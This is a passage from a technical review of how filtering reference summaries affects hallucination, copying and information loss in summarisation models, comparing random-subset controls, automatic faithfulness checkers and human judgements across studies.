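The random model may also have been trained differently from the others. In English it scored 37.46 on ROUGE-L, while the model trained on every pair scored 32.51. Removing 40% of the English data at random should not raise ROUGE by 5 points. Compared with the model trained on every pair, the random model had a higher ROUGE in all 14 languages with more than 25,000 training pairs and a lower one in 28 of the other 31. The overlap model shows the same jump in English. Perhaps training sampled the larger languages more often for both controls, though Aharoni and colleagues do not comment on this.

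This probably matters less for the entailment scores. In the 14 larger languages, the random subset raised the score by 7.6 points on average and the filter by 11.1. In the 31 smaller ones, the gains were 4.3 and 6.4. The random subset gives about two thirds of the filter's gain in both groups, although its ROUGE rose in one group and mostly fell in the other. The two-thirds estimate comes from one run of each model, and there is an unexplained difference between them.

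### Three checkers combined

Guo and colleagues also used a random subset, with three English datasets and a smaller model, BART-base. Their filtered collection, SummFC, relies on three different kinds of checker: BERTScore precision, measured against the source; BARTScore, the log probability that a pretrained BART model gives the reference given the source; and DAE, the entailment model for grammatical links between words.

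They compared DAE, BERTScore and BARTScore on FRANK before combining them. FRANK is a set of 2,250 generated summaries in which people have marked and classified the errors. DAE was best at detecting information that a reader cannot verify in the source, which is the typical fault of XSum references. It did poorly on other types of error, such as a wrong participant in an event or a wrong connection between two statements, partly because it checks only one link at a time. BERTScore and BARTScore caught some of these errors.

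Removing the worst quarter of pairs under each of the three checkers left between 53% and 58% of the pairs. It would have left 42% if the checkers' selections were independent and 75% if they were identical, so the selections overlap a good deal but not completely.

The table shows the scores of models trained on all the pairs, on a random subset and on the filtered pairs. Higher is better in every column, so a BARTScore closer to zero is better.

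| Dataset | Training data | BERTScore | BARTScore | DAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | All 204,045 pairs | 0.8944 | −2.452 | 0.420 |
| XSum | Random 118,427 | 0.8973 | −2.386 | 0.413 |
| XSum | Filtered 118,427 | 0.8982 | −2.383 | 0.447 |
| XL-Sum (English) | All 306,522 pairs | 0.8961 | −2.594 | 0.470 |
| XL-Sum (English) | Random 161,200 | 0.8979 | −2.537 | 0.461 |
| XL-Sum (English) | Filtered 161,200 | 0.8989 | −2.501 | 0.512 |
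| CNN/DailyMail | All 287,113 pairs | 0.9346 | −2.577 | 0.900 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Random 153,666 | 0.9332 | −2.662 | 0.905 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Filtered 153,666 | 0.9364 | −2.600 | 0.907 |

On XSum, training on the random subset gives 76% of the filter's gain in BERTScore and 96% of its gain in BARTScore. It gives none of the gain in DAE, where the resulting model scored slightly below the one trained on all the data. On XL-Sum, it gives a little over 60% of the gain in BERTScore and BARTScore, and none in DAE.

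One possible reason is that BERTScore and BARTScore both reward wording that stays close to the source. Pretrained BART starts out copying heavily, so a model with less training may copy more and score well on both without having learned anything about unsupported details. DAE is the checker most sensitive to such details, and by its scores the whole gain comes from the choice of pairs. But DAE also helped to choose those pairs, so the higher DAE scores may reflect selection for what DAE measures rather than greater faithfulness.

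The results differ on CNN/DailyMail, where training on the random subset lowered BERTScore and BARTScore, and even the filtered model had a worse BARTScore than the model trained on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues point out that the BART model inside BARTScore was itself fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, which biases the metric on that dataset. The dataset's references are also much cleaner, so a filter has less to remove.

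They also report scores on BLANC, which played no part in the filtering. BLANC tests how much a summary helps a language model fill in words blanked out of the source, so it measures usefulness more than faithfulness. On XSum, the score was 0.0729 for the random subset, 0.0732 for all the pairs and 0.0738 for the filtered ones. The differences are statistically significant, but the filtered pairs' gain of less than 1% over all the pairs is unlikely to matter to a reader.

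### Why less training might reduce hallucination

The earlier argument about guessing gives no reason to expect a smaller training set to help. If 20 of every 100 headlines end with an unsupported "Thursday", about 10 of a random 50 will too, so the probability of "Thursday" that minimises the loss is still about 0.20. A random subset can reduce guessing only if the network does not reach the minimum loss.

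This is plausible for a pretrained network. It has already learned to reproduce and rearrange text before it sees any summaries, but it must learn from the references which unsupported details journalists like to add. Wan and Bansal argue that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the hallucinations in its dataset and can make it forget factual behaviour it learned in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning for fewer steps would do less of this damage.

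Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested the idea directly in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, a set of broadcast interviews, and examined each model at ten points during training. At each point, they had the model summarise the same 800 articles and used DAE-style checkers to count the sentences with errors. They expected errors to decline as the models learned.

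On XSum, by contrast, BART's summaries were about as abstractive as the references after 10% of training and stayed at that level. Over the rest of training, ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 to 44.7, but the share of sentences with errors gradually rose too. Since abstractiveness had stopped changing, more rewording cannot explain the extra errors. Some of the ROUGE gain may come from guesses that happened to match the reference.

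The pattern was different on the two cleaner datasets. There the error rate followed abstractiveness closely, and rose when the summaries copied less.

Individual words show the same order of learning. In one XSum article, army explosives experts examine a suspect package at an MP's office in Belfast. The model learned early to give a high probability to "package", which is in the source. The reference also contains "Party", which Goyal and colleagues class as hallucinated. The model learned that word later and never predicted it as confidently.

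They also ran an experiment that separates the length of training from its content. After 5,000 ordinary steps on XSum, they trained BART for another 5,000 while excluding the hardest-to-predict half of the words from the loss. Errors fell, and the finished model made fewer than a standard BART trained for the same 10,000 steps. ROUGE and abstractiveness stayed about the same. The harm therefore comes from continuing to train on words that the source does not determine, not from long training itself.

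When they instead skipped the half of the references with the highest average loss, faithfulness did not improve. They suggest that three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary hardly affect its average loss. The result is also evidence about the effect of dataset size, because skipping half the references at each step reduces the training data, and that reduction alone did not help.

For another comparison, Choubey and colleagues took a BART model already trained on all of XSum, trained two copies further on random subsets, and averaged the three as a baseline. The share of XSum summaries that pass DAE fell by 1.3 points with this average, but rose by 6.6 points with the "expert" described earlier, which was trained further on clean pairs. On CNN/DailyMail, the share fell from 75.0% for the original model to 67.4% for the average. Further training made the models less faithful when the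 pairs were random, as Goyal and colleagues would predict, and more faithful when the pairs were clean. However, the expert and the average were built differently, and DAE, which scored the summaries, had also selected the clean pairs.

Shorter training does not fully explain the random subset's success. In the 45-language experiment, the model trained on every pair could reach at most 67.82 with early stopping, at its best-entailment checkpoint. The random model scored 69.62, and its checkpoint was not chosen for entailment. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the random XSum model probably trained for about 40% fewer steps than the full one, because the library's default settings fix the number of passes through the data. It should therefore have made fewer errors according to DAE, based on the curve that Goyal and colleagues found, but it did slightly worse.

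The benefit of a smaller set also seems to depend on how noisy the references are. If they contain few unsupported details, a model gains little from learning fewer of them. The benefit appears on XSum and XL-Sum, but on CNN/DailyMail two of the three checkers gave the full data higher scores. On the biomedical abstracts of Paraskevopoulou and colleagues, FineSurE, which was not used to choose the data, scored the random 5,000 pairs below the whole pool and the selected 5,000 above it. Reducing the data at random made the summaries worse there, so the choice of pairs must account for more than the entire gain.

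### Scores from a different checker

Roit and colleagues worked with XSum and T5-XXL, a pretrained network with 11 billion parameters. Their entailment model passed 60% of the training pairs. They trained a standard model on all the pairs, a second on the filtered pairs and a third on all the pairs with control tokens, and tested each on the full test set. They stopped training the standard model when its ROUGE on held-out data levelled off, and trained the filtered one in a similar way.

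Their own method instead uses the same checker to train the standard model further. The model writes summaries, and they reward it when the checker judges that a summary follows from the article and penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. They trained one version with a weak penalty and one with a stronger penalty.

To score the results, they used both their entailment model and Q², a question-answering checker similar to FEQA.

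| Training method | Entailment (own checker) | Q² | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 |
| Filtered pairs | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| All pairs with control tokens | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| Reward, stronger penalty | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Reward, weak penalty | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 |

Filtering raised the score from the entailment model used as the filter by 10.6 points but raised Q² by only 1.9. Control tokens scored lower than filtering on the entailment model and slightly higher on Q², so the two checkers rank the two baselines differently on faithfulness.

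Q² and the entailment score use different scales, so a smaller rise in Q² does not by itself mean that the rise in the entailment score is inflated. But in the rewarded models, Q² rose 38% as much as the entailment score with the stronger penalty (7.3 points against 19.2) and 45% as much with the weak one. In the filtered model, it rose only 18% as much. Q² can evidently register a large improvement, and it showed a smaller one in the filtered model than the entailment score would suggest. This is surprising because the rewarded models optimised the entailment score directly, which ought to have inflated their scores more.

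Chaudhury and colleagues compared more checkers by filtering XSum with each of three and fine-tuning a PEGASUS model on each selection. The first is an entailment model trained on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. The second, SummaC, applies entailment to pairs of sentences rather than the whole article at once. The third, FactCC, was trained on summaries that a program had altered, for instance by swapping names and numbers. The table also includes FactGraph, which was trained on human labels and not used for filtering.

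| Training data | ANLI | SummaC | FactCC | FactGraph | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 75.9 | 22.9 | 32.6 | 19.3 | 44.1 |
| Filtered by ANLI | 69.3 | 23.1 | 35.4 | 18.6 | 43.6 |
| Filtered by SummaC | 69.7 | 27.3 | 38.8 | 30.6 | 38.1 |
| Filtered by FactCC | 66.7 | 23.2 | 44.5 | 24.0 | 42.0 |

Filtering by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 11.9 points but lowered the ANLI score by 9.2, so whether the filter looks helpful or harmful depends on which score is used. This seems to show the risk of judging a filter by its own checker.

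But the first row is not a fair baseline. Filtering by ANLI also lowered the ANLI score, from 75.9 to 69.3, which is hard to explain if the filter works. One reason may be that the chosen threshold left only 6,476 pairs, about 3% of XSum. Chaudhury and colleagues did not train a model on 6,476 random pairs, so the effect of losing the other 97% is unknown.

Their other results suggest that the baseline may also differ from the filtered model in its training history. They trained "correctors" to rewrite the baseline's summaries, and these scored between 66.5 and 71.3 on ANLI. When they instead generated several summaries with the baseline and used a checker to pick the best, the scores ran from 75.5 to 86.8. Every model they fine-tuned for these experiments scored 71.3 or lower, while summaries taken directly from the baseline scored 75.5 or higher. If the baseline is a publicly released model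 that was trained differently, the fall in the ANLI score is weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

Comparing the filtered models with one another is safer because they share a starting point and a training procedure, although they were trained on different numbers of pairs. The FactCC-filtered model scores highest on FactCC, well ahead of the SummaC-filtered model, which scores highest on SummaC. On FactGraph, which was not used as a filter, the SummaC-filtered model scores 30.6, against 24.0 for the FactCC-filtered model. A developer choosing between these filters would therefore pick a different one depending on whether they measured faithfulness with FactCC or FactGraph.

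The checkers disagree because they respond to different things. When Chaudhury and colleagues compared scores on XSum summaries, ANLI and FactCC were almost uncorrelated, at 0.02 and 0.04 depending on which of the two had selected the summaries. SummaC and FactGraph were more strongly correlated, at 0.34 and 0.39. A model's score can therefore improve a lot on one checker while staying the same on another, even though each checker separates faithful from unfaithful summaries fairly well when tested against human labels.

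Choubey and colleagues found a similar gap with entity matching. They trained a model to correct the names in a finished summary, using only XSum pairs in which every name in the reference appears in the source. It raised the entity precision of their base summariser's output from 63.8% to 73.0% and the DAE pass rate from 34.8% to 40.1%. Scores from two other checkers did not improve. The score from an entailment model trained on MultiNLI went from 22.7 to 22.3, and the score from the question-based QAFactEval went from 2.104 to 2.098. The corrector had learned to use names from the source, but perhaps not always the right ones.

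More recent work tries to rely less on any single checker. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), several checkers compare pairs of generated summaries, and training leaves out the pairs on which they disagree. On XSum, this removed 29% to 37% of the pairs, depending on the model. When ChatGPT classified the errors in the trained models' summaries, most types had become less frequent. Requiring agreement protects against errors specific to one checker, but not errors they all share.

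### What human judges noticed

People are the best available judges of whether a summary has become more faithful, and two of the experiments had them judge summaries from filtered models. Aharoni and colleagues recruited 388 raters, who first had to pass a 25-question test. For each model, three raters read each of 100 summaries per language. They counted a summary as attributable if all of it could accurately follow the words "According to the news article". The table gives the share of positive answers and the average summary length relative to the references.

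| Training data | Checkpoint chosen by | Attributable | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | ROUGE | 44% | 0.93 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 46% | 0.89 |
| All pairs, labelled | ROUGE | 49% | 1.00 |
| All pairs | Entailment | 47% | 0.88 |
| Filtered | Entailment | 52% | 0.87 |
| All pairs, labelled | Entailment | 47% | 0.81 |
| Human references | – | 31% | 1.00 |

The filter accounts for only part of the rise from 44% to 52%, because those figures compare a late checkpoint of the unfiltered model with an early checkpoint of the filtered one. With checkpoints chosen by the same criterion, filtering added 2 points at the best-ROUGE checkpoints and 5 points at the best-entailment ones. Choosing an earlier checkpoint of the unfiltered model added 3 points and required no extra training.

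With 4,500 summaries per model, a gap of 5 points is well outside sampling error, and a gap of 2 points is borderline. At the best-ROUGE checkpoints, the checker's entailment score was 72.17 for both the filtered and labelled models, but the share of summaries that raters judged attributable was 3 points higher for the labelled model.

Length does not explain the 5-point gap. Shorter summaries make fewer claims and so have fewer chances to be wrong, but the two models' summaries were almost equally long in that comparison, at 0.88 and 0.87 of the reference length. The shortest summaries, from the labelled model's best-entailment checkpoint, were no more attributable than the unfiltered model's.

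An example from Aharoni and colleagues shows that the improvement can be partial. A French article reports a second death from cholera in Algeria, announced on a Saturday, and recalls that the previous count, from Friday, was 41 confirmed and 88 suspected cases. The unfiltered model wrote that there had been several deaths and that suspected cases had reached 100. The filtered model wrote that on Saturday the ministry had announced 41 confirmed cases and 88 suspected ones. Aharoni and colleagues describe these numbers as correct, and both are in the source. The filtered model no longer made up a figure, but it attributed Friday's figures to Saturday.

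Roit and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 XSum summaries per model. The judgements were favourable 27.3% of the time for the model trained on all pairs and 31.3% for the filtered one, with 95% intervals of about 5 points either way. If the two models were equally faithful, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The intervals may also be too narrow, since they treat 300 judgements of 100 summaries as independent. The same judges could detect a large effect, since the model trained with a reward and a weak penalty scored 56.6%. The result is compatible with a modest benefit from filtering or none, but not with an improvement as large as the 10.6-point rise in the entailment score might suggest if read as a count of faithful summaries.

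The patient-summary experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues controls for training-set size. Both versions of Llama were trained on exactly 100 examples, and the one trained on repaired references hallucinated less. But the experiment repaired references instead of filtering them, and the students who judged the summaries had also marked the errors in the training references, using the same guidelines. Any mistaken idea they shared about what counts as supported would affect both the training data and the scores, as a checker's mistakes would.

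No study has yet had people compare a model trained on filtered summaries with one trained on a random subset of the same size. If the true gap were 3 points, a study would need roughly 4,300 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Aharoni and colleagues collected slightly more than that for each model in their human evaluation, but they did not include the random-subset model.

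## Whether filtered models copy more of the source

A summary that repeats a sentence from its source is almost always faithful, but copying takes no skill at summarising, and a much simpler program could do it. If a faithfulness scorer gives its highest scores to reference summaries that copy, the filter will favour those references, and a model trained on them will be more faithful only because it rewords less.

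The suspicion that filtered models copy more has some basis. In *FEQA*, Durmus and colleagues had people judge sentences from several summarisation systems, excluding sentences copied whole from the source. On average, 95% of the judges called a sentence from the BERTSum system faithful when it was trained on CNN/DailyMail, and 61% when it was trained on XSum. In its CNN/DailyMail summaries, 5% of the words were missing from the source, compared with 29% for XSum. The training data also affected the amount of copying more than the model's design did. A filter that favours copied references would therefore probably produce a model that copies.

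### Checkers that reward copying

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested whether checkers favour copying, using human faithfulness ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and at 0.59 with density, which measures the length of copied runs. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone matched the human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC, although it does not measure meaning.

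They then checked how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as the human raters did. Across all pairs, density was right 81% of the time, DAE 80% and FactCC 79%. Among systems that people rated highly faithful and that didn't copy very heavily, all three were right only 38% to 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A new checker, trained so that its internal representation of a summary would not reveal the density, was right 85% of the time overall and 59% of the time in this harder group. None of the filters described so far used such a checker.

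Copying also affects comparisons between datasets. Guo and colleagues found that all three of their checkers rated the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail far above those in XSum and XL-Sum, and they attribute the gap to CNN/DailyMail's low level of abstraction. A single threshold applied to a mixture of the three datasets would therefore keep mostly CNN/DailyMail examples, whose summaries copy the most from their sources.

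### The trade-off curve

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much faithfulness a model can gain from copying alone. They used Gigaword and WikiHow because CNN/DailyMail has too little rewording and XSum has too many hallucinations. They sorted the training pairs by the share of words in the reference summary that were copied from the source, then divided them into quarters, which in Gigaword had between 900,000 and 990,000 pairs each. They fine-tuned one BART model on each quarter and a baseline on all the pairs, then had each model summarise the same 200 articles. Three crowd workers judged each summary, and a model's score is the average percentage of workers who called its summaries faithful.

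The table also includes loss truncation, masking with DAE and a "selector" that Ladhak and colleagues built themselves. (The two WikiHow columns seem to be swapped in the paper's table of quartile results. The figures below assume so, which agrees with its other results.)

| Model | Gigaword: copied-word share | Gigaword: faithful | WikiHow: copied-word share | WikiHow: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
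| Quarter that copies least | 50.25 | 71.83 | 67.82 | 81.34 |
| Second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 | 76.21 | 85.34 |
| Third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 | 80.35 | 87.59 |
| Quarter that copies most | 86.94 | 89.17 | 91.08 | 90.19 |
| All pairs | 76.12 | 83.33 | 82.76 | 86.94 |
| DAE masking | 78.23 | 86.33 | 84.15 | 88.83 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 84.93 | 87.84 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 78.67 | 87.84 |

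Plotting the four quarter models and joining the points gives a trade-off curve, which shows the faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. A method that improves faithfulness beyond what copying provides should lie above it. On Gigaword, loss truncation lies between the third and fourth quarters, so the curve predicts

86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) ≈ 87.8

Loss truncation scored 87.17, slightly below the curve. DAE masking scored 86.33, compared with a predicted score of about 87.5. On WikiHow, loss truncation was again below the curve (88.7 predicted, 87.84 actual), while masking was slightly above it (88.5 predicted, 88.83 actual). Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from these methods comes from copying.

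The Gigaword figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the baseline is itself well below the curve. The baseline scored 83.33, but the curve predicts 87.1 at its copied-word share. At the rate the curve implies, loss truncation's extra copying accounts for only 0.6 points of its 3.8-point gain over the baseline, or about a sixth. The experiment does show that a model trained on a quarter of the data, chosen only for how much it copies, can do as well as loss truncation.

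Part of the baseline's shortfall may be due to the size of its training set. The quarter models were trained on a quarter of the data, and in some of the experiments in the previous section, training on a smaller random set also reduced unsupported statements. Ladhak and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a model on a random quarter. The differences of 0.6 or 1.2 points from the curve could also be due to chance, since each model's score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points even if all 600 judgements of it were independent.

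Training the quarter models is also a form of pair filtering, with pairs selected by their share of copied words. The model trained on the third quarter of Gigaword copied slightly less than the baseline and still scored 3.3 points higher, so filtering can help without increasing copying. But Ladhak and colleagues didn't test filters that remove whole pairs based on entailment or names, so their results aren't direct evidence about the filters in most of the experiments above.

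### A model that copies less and is no less faithful

Summaries can be faithful without copying more of the source. For each article, Ladhak and colleagues took the summaries from the four quarter models and picked the most abstractive of those the judges rated most faithful. On Gigaword, this gave a faithfulness score of 98% with a copied-word share of 63.55%. The 98% is somewhat inflated, because the same judgements were used to choose and score the summaries. Still, for most articles at least one model had produced a faithful headline, often without much copying.

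The selector is meant to make this choice without the judges' help. It is a version of FactCC that Ladhak and colleagues trained further on the human judgements and tested on articles held out from that training. It chooses the most abstractive of the four summaries whose score is above a threshold. On Gigaword, it lowered the copied-word share from the baseline's 76.12 to 64.58 and raised faithfulness from 83.33 to 84.17, which is about 2.5 points above the curve. The rise in faithfulness is too small to rely on, but copying fell substantially with no apparent loss of faithfulness.

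For a WikiHow article on how to describe study participants, the model trained with loss truncation wrote "Describe people who take part in your study", which repeats the article's wording. The selector chose "Describe all participants thoroughly and with care." The article supports both summaries. However, the selector needs four trained models and several hundred human-judged summaries, which takes much more work than running a checker once over the training data.

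### Controlling copying while the model writes

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, kept each trained model as it was and changed how it generated summaries. They multiply the probability of a candidate summary by a penalty for every run of words copied from the source. For a run f of |f| words, the penalty is

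λ(f) = 2^(−|f|² / h²)

where h is the length at which the penalty is one half. With h = 2, a copied run of four words multiplies the probability by 1/16, while two separate runs of two words multiply it by 1/4, so long runs cost much more than scattered words. Using 1/λ instead turns the penalty into a reward for copying.

They measured abstractiveness with a score called MINT, which is 100% minus the harmonic mean of five measures of overlap between summary and source. Four of these are the shares of the summary's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the source. The fifth is the share of the summary's words in the longest sequence that the two texts have in common, allowing gaps. Human judges then assessed 600 summaries for each model and setting.

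With no penalty, judges found 91.2% of the CNN/DailyMail model's summaries consistent with the source, against 45.3% for the XSum model. But the CNN/DailyMail summaries were also much less abstractive, with a MINT score of 17.6% against 80.8%. To compare the models at equal abstractiveness, Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results and estimated consistency at a MINT of 50%, which gave 84.4% for CNN/DailyMail and 56.7% for XSum. About 60% of the original gap remains, although the XSum estimate lies slightly outside the range they tested.

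A smaller comparison bears more directly on filtering. Multi-News pairs summaries by professional editors with groups of news articles. Dreyer and colleagues trained one model on the first 800 words of each group and another on the first 500, which leaves more of each reference unsupported. At a MINT of 50%, the 800-word model scored 68.9% and the 500-word model 64.4%, so better-supported references seem to help even when copying is held constant. The 500-word model also saw less text at test time, which may explain part of the difference.

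Dreyer and colleagues suggest an adjusted score, (2F + A)/3, for comparing systems without generating summaries at several settings. F is the percentage of consistent summaries and A is MINT. They acknowledge that no weighting is correct in principle. The adjustment reduces the reward for copying but doesn't remove it, since a program that copied whole sentences and never made an error would score about 66.7, the same as BART on CNN/DailyMail.

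### Copying after pair filtering

Two experiments measured copying in models trained on filtered pairs. The XSum experiment of Roit and colleagues gives the clearer result.

| Training method | Copied-word share | Density | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68.93 | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Filtered pairs | 69.21 | 0.81 | 20.7 |
| All pairs with control tokens | 69.83 | 0.82 | 20.9 |
| Reward, stronger penalty | 72.08 | 0.91 | 20.1 |
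| Reward, weak penalty | 75.03 | 0.98 | 17.7 |

Filtering raised the copied-word share by only 0.28 points. Because the summaries were a word shorter, the average number of copied words fell from 15.0 to 14.4, and new words fell from 6.7 to 6.4. More copying therefore cannot explain why the filtered model scored 10.6 points higher on the entailment model.

The density figures are less informative. Under the definition given earlier, 0.79 would mean that a typical summary copies one two-word phrase and otherwise only scattered single words. But Dreyer and colleagues report a density of 2.4 for BART on the same dataset. Roit and colleagues found copied runs with a standard Python routine that looks for matches in the same order in both texts, so it probably missed many. The small change from 0.79 to 0.81 is still consistent with the copied-word share.

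Copying increased more in Matsumaru and colleagues' headline experiment. Their support score rose by 2.2 points with filtering and by another 2.3 after refilling. Since the headlines averaged about eight words, filtering added roughly one copied word to every five or six headlines. In Japanese, the score rose by only 1.0 point with filtering and another 0.5 after refilling.

The share of copied words can also rise because the model invents less. The baseline's headline about the village patrol was "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", and the refilled model's was "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five". If "Kill" doesn't match "killed", the source contains four of the six words in the first headline and four of the five in the second. The share rises from 67% to 80%, but the number of copied words stays the same.

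Ladhak and colleagues' trade-off curve gives a rough idea of how much of Matsumaru and colleagues' gain could come from copying, since both studies used Gigaword and their baselines copied a similar share of words. On that curve, the 4.5-point rise in copying after refilling would add 0.9 to 3.4 points of faithfulness, depending on whether the flattest or steepest part is used. The human judge found a gain of 8.3 points. This suggests that copying doesn't explain the whole gain, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and the two studies used different networks and judges.

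Matsumaru and colleagues' refilling probably increased copying because it added model-written headlines to the training data. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, found that a model's summaries copy in longer runs than the references it learned from. On biomedical articles, density, which reflects the length of these runs, was 5.9 for the references and 13.0 for the summaries. A further round of training on model-written summaries raised it to an average of 14.0. The further rise in copying after refilling is therefore weak evidence about the filter's effect.

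Differences between the datasets may explain why filtering alone increased copying on Gigaword but hardly at all on XSum. Durmus and colleagues found that no XSum reference in *FEQA*'s test data copied or shortened a single source sentence, so a filter has few heavily copied references to favour. Gigaword headlines vary much more, from close copies of the first sentence to almost complete rewordings.

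The two studies also used different checkers and networks. Roit and colleagues' checker was trained on ANLI, whose deliberately difficult examples may have made it rely less on shared words. Matsumaru and colleagues trained their headline networks from scratch, so everything those networks learned about how much to copy came from the filtered pairs. Roit and colleagues used a T5 model, which had already learned to write from other text. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

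The poor result of the overlap subset in Aharoni and colleagues' 45-language experiment also counts against copying as the main explanation. However, neither they nor Guo and colleagues reported how much their models copied, so there is no direct comparison of copying between a filtered model and a random-subset control.

### Large language models

The link between copying and faithfulness may be weaker in the best language models. *UniSumEval* (2024) compared abstractiveness with human ratings of faithfulness and found that more abstractive summaries were less faithful among older models and open-source language models, but not among proprietary ones. When a model makes few errors of any kind, differences in copying can't account for much difference in faithfulness.

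Extra copying can still help. *BLooP* (2026) encourages a language model to reuse pairs of adjacent words from the source as it writes, without further training. This made summaries more faithful according to both human judges and automatic measures, and the judges found them no less readable. But Llama's summaries then included only 2.0% of the words that appeared in the reference summaries but not in the source, down from 4.0%. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), which summarises retrieved documents to answer questions, extractive summaries scored highest on the faithfulness checker MiniCheck, while abstractive ones overlapped most with the correct answers.

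The choice of training summaries also affects copying. *SCURank* (2026) trained smaller models on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles written by language models. Using summaries from a more varied set of language models lowered the copied-word share and density of the output, though the trained models still copied more than the language models or human writers did. Someone who replaces references with generated ones can therefore reduce copying by choosing which models write them, whether or not they also filter for faithfulness.

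Recent work on faithfulness often doesn't measure copying. Huang and colleagues, whose baseline trains only on summaries that GPT-4o had passed, evaluated with G-Eval, AlignScore and BARTScore, none of which separates faithful rewording from copying. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* comes closer to controlling for copying. Its checkers compare two summaries deliberately chosen to have similar wording, such as the two most probable outputs for the same article, which limits how far the preferred summary can differ in style. But one of the checkers measures similarity to the source, so when two summaries differ by a single phrase, it may still score the one that repeats the source's words higher.

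## What information filtered models leave out

A summary can be faithful without copying and still contain too little information. A model trained on filtered data might mention fewer of the important facts in the source. It might also stop adding true background that the source omits, or summarise one kind of article badly because filtering removed so many examples of it. ROUGE, the usual score, can't distinguish these losses from the intended effect of filtering.

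### Why a fall in ROUGE is ambiguous

Suppose the reference is "Scottish cyclist Archibald wins gold in Paris" and, as in the original XSum pair, the source doesn't mention Paris. An output that leaves out "in Paris" and one that leaves out "Scottish cyclist" both have a ROUGE-1 score of 83, because each matches five of the seven words and adds none. But the first omits only the unsupported location, while the second omits a fact from the source and keeps the unsupported location.

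The problem is worse when references are short. One unsupported word makes up an eighth of an average Gigaword headline but less than 2% of a CNN/DailyMail reference. Tejaswin and colleagues cite this as one reason flawed references lower scores more on Gigaword.

They also point out that the Pyramid method, which counts content units, assumes that the reference is true. The original XSum reference about Archibald, which is longer than the example above, has four units. The source supports only two of them: that this was her second title in two nights and that she is an Olympic champion. A perfectly faithful summary could therefore score at most 50%.

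One solution is to count only the supported entities in the reference, as *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* does with its faithful-adjusted recall. In the example, leaving out "in Paris" keeps this recall at 100%, while leaving out "Scottish cyclist" halves it. In the hospital data, filtering lowered faithful-adjusted recall by only 1.3 points. People can also rate a summary's relevance against the source, without seeing the reference. A third option is to test separately on articles with supported references and those with unsupported ones.

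### Separate tests for supported and unsupported references

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report results for both groups in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*. Their method, FROST, trains a model to list the names, dates and numbers it will use, then write the summary. They filtered XSum by keeping only pairs in which every entity in the reference occurs in the source, which left 62,700 of 204,000 training pairs, or 31%.

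They split the test set by the same rule. About 3,500 references use only entities from the source, and 7,800 include at least one from outside. The table compares an ordinary PEGASUS model with its FROST version. Specificity measures how well the entities in the output agree with those in the reference, combining precision and recall into a score out of 100. The last two columns are human ratings from 1 to 5.

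| Reference entities | Model | Training pairs | ROUGE-1 | Specificity | Entity precision | Faithfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in source | PEGASUS | All | 44.7 | 60.9 | 80.0% | 4.20 | 4.09 |
| All in source | PEGASUS | Filtered | 44.1 | 63.5 | 88.7% | 4.39 | 4.14 |
| All in source | FROST | All | 45.1 | 63.0 | 75.1% | 4.13 | 4.11 |
| All in source | FROST | Filtered | 44.9 | 66.0 | 80.6% | 4.19 | 4.19 |
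| Some from outside | PEGASUS | All | 48.9 | 50.2 | 36.1% | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| Some from outside | PEGASUS | Filtered | 44.7 | 40.8 | 50.1% | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Some from outside | FROST | All | 49.0 | 52.1 | 35.7% | 3.31 | 2.81 |
| Some from outside | FROST | Filtered | 44.3 | 39.1 | 49.1% | 3.55 | 3.16 |

When the source contained all the information needed, filtering lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.2 to 0.6 points and raised specificity by about 3 points. The models seem to have lost little of the content in the source, despite training on 69% fewer pairs. When the references mentioned entities that were not in the source, ROUGE-1 fell by more than 4 points and specificity by 9 to 13, but human ratings rose.

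Over the whole test set, PEGASUS would lose about 3 points of ROUGE-1, and roughly 94% of that loss would come from articles whose references use outside entities. The human ratings suggest that filtering did not damage the model, though a researcher who saw only the overall score might conclude that it had. However, the ratings cover only 50 articles per group, and none of the differences between a model and its filtered version is statistically significant.

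In one example, the reference states that Walsall signed the defender Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract. When trained on all pairs, FROST wrote "Liam Leahy on a two-year deal". The first name is wrong and the contract length is right, but the length isn't in the source. The version trained on filtered data left out the contract and still invented a first name, "Conor".

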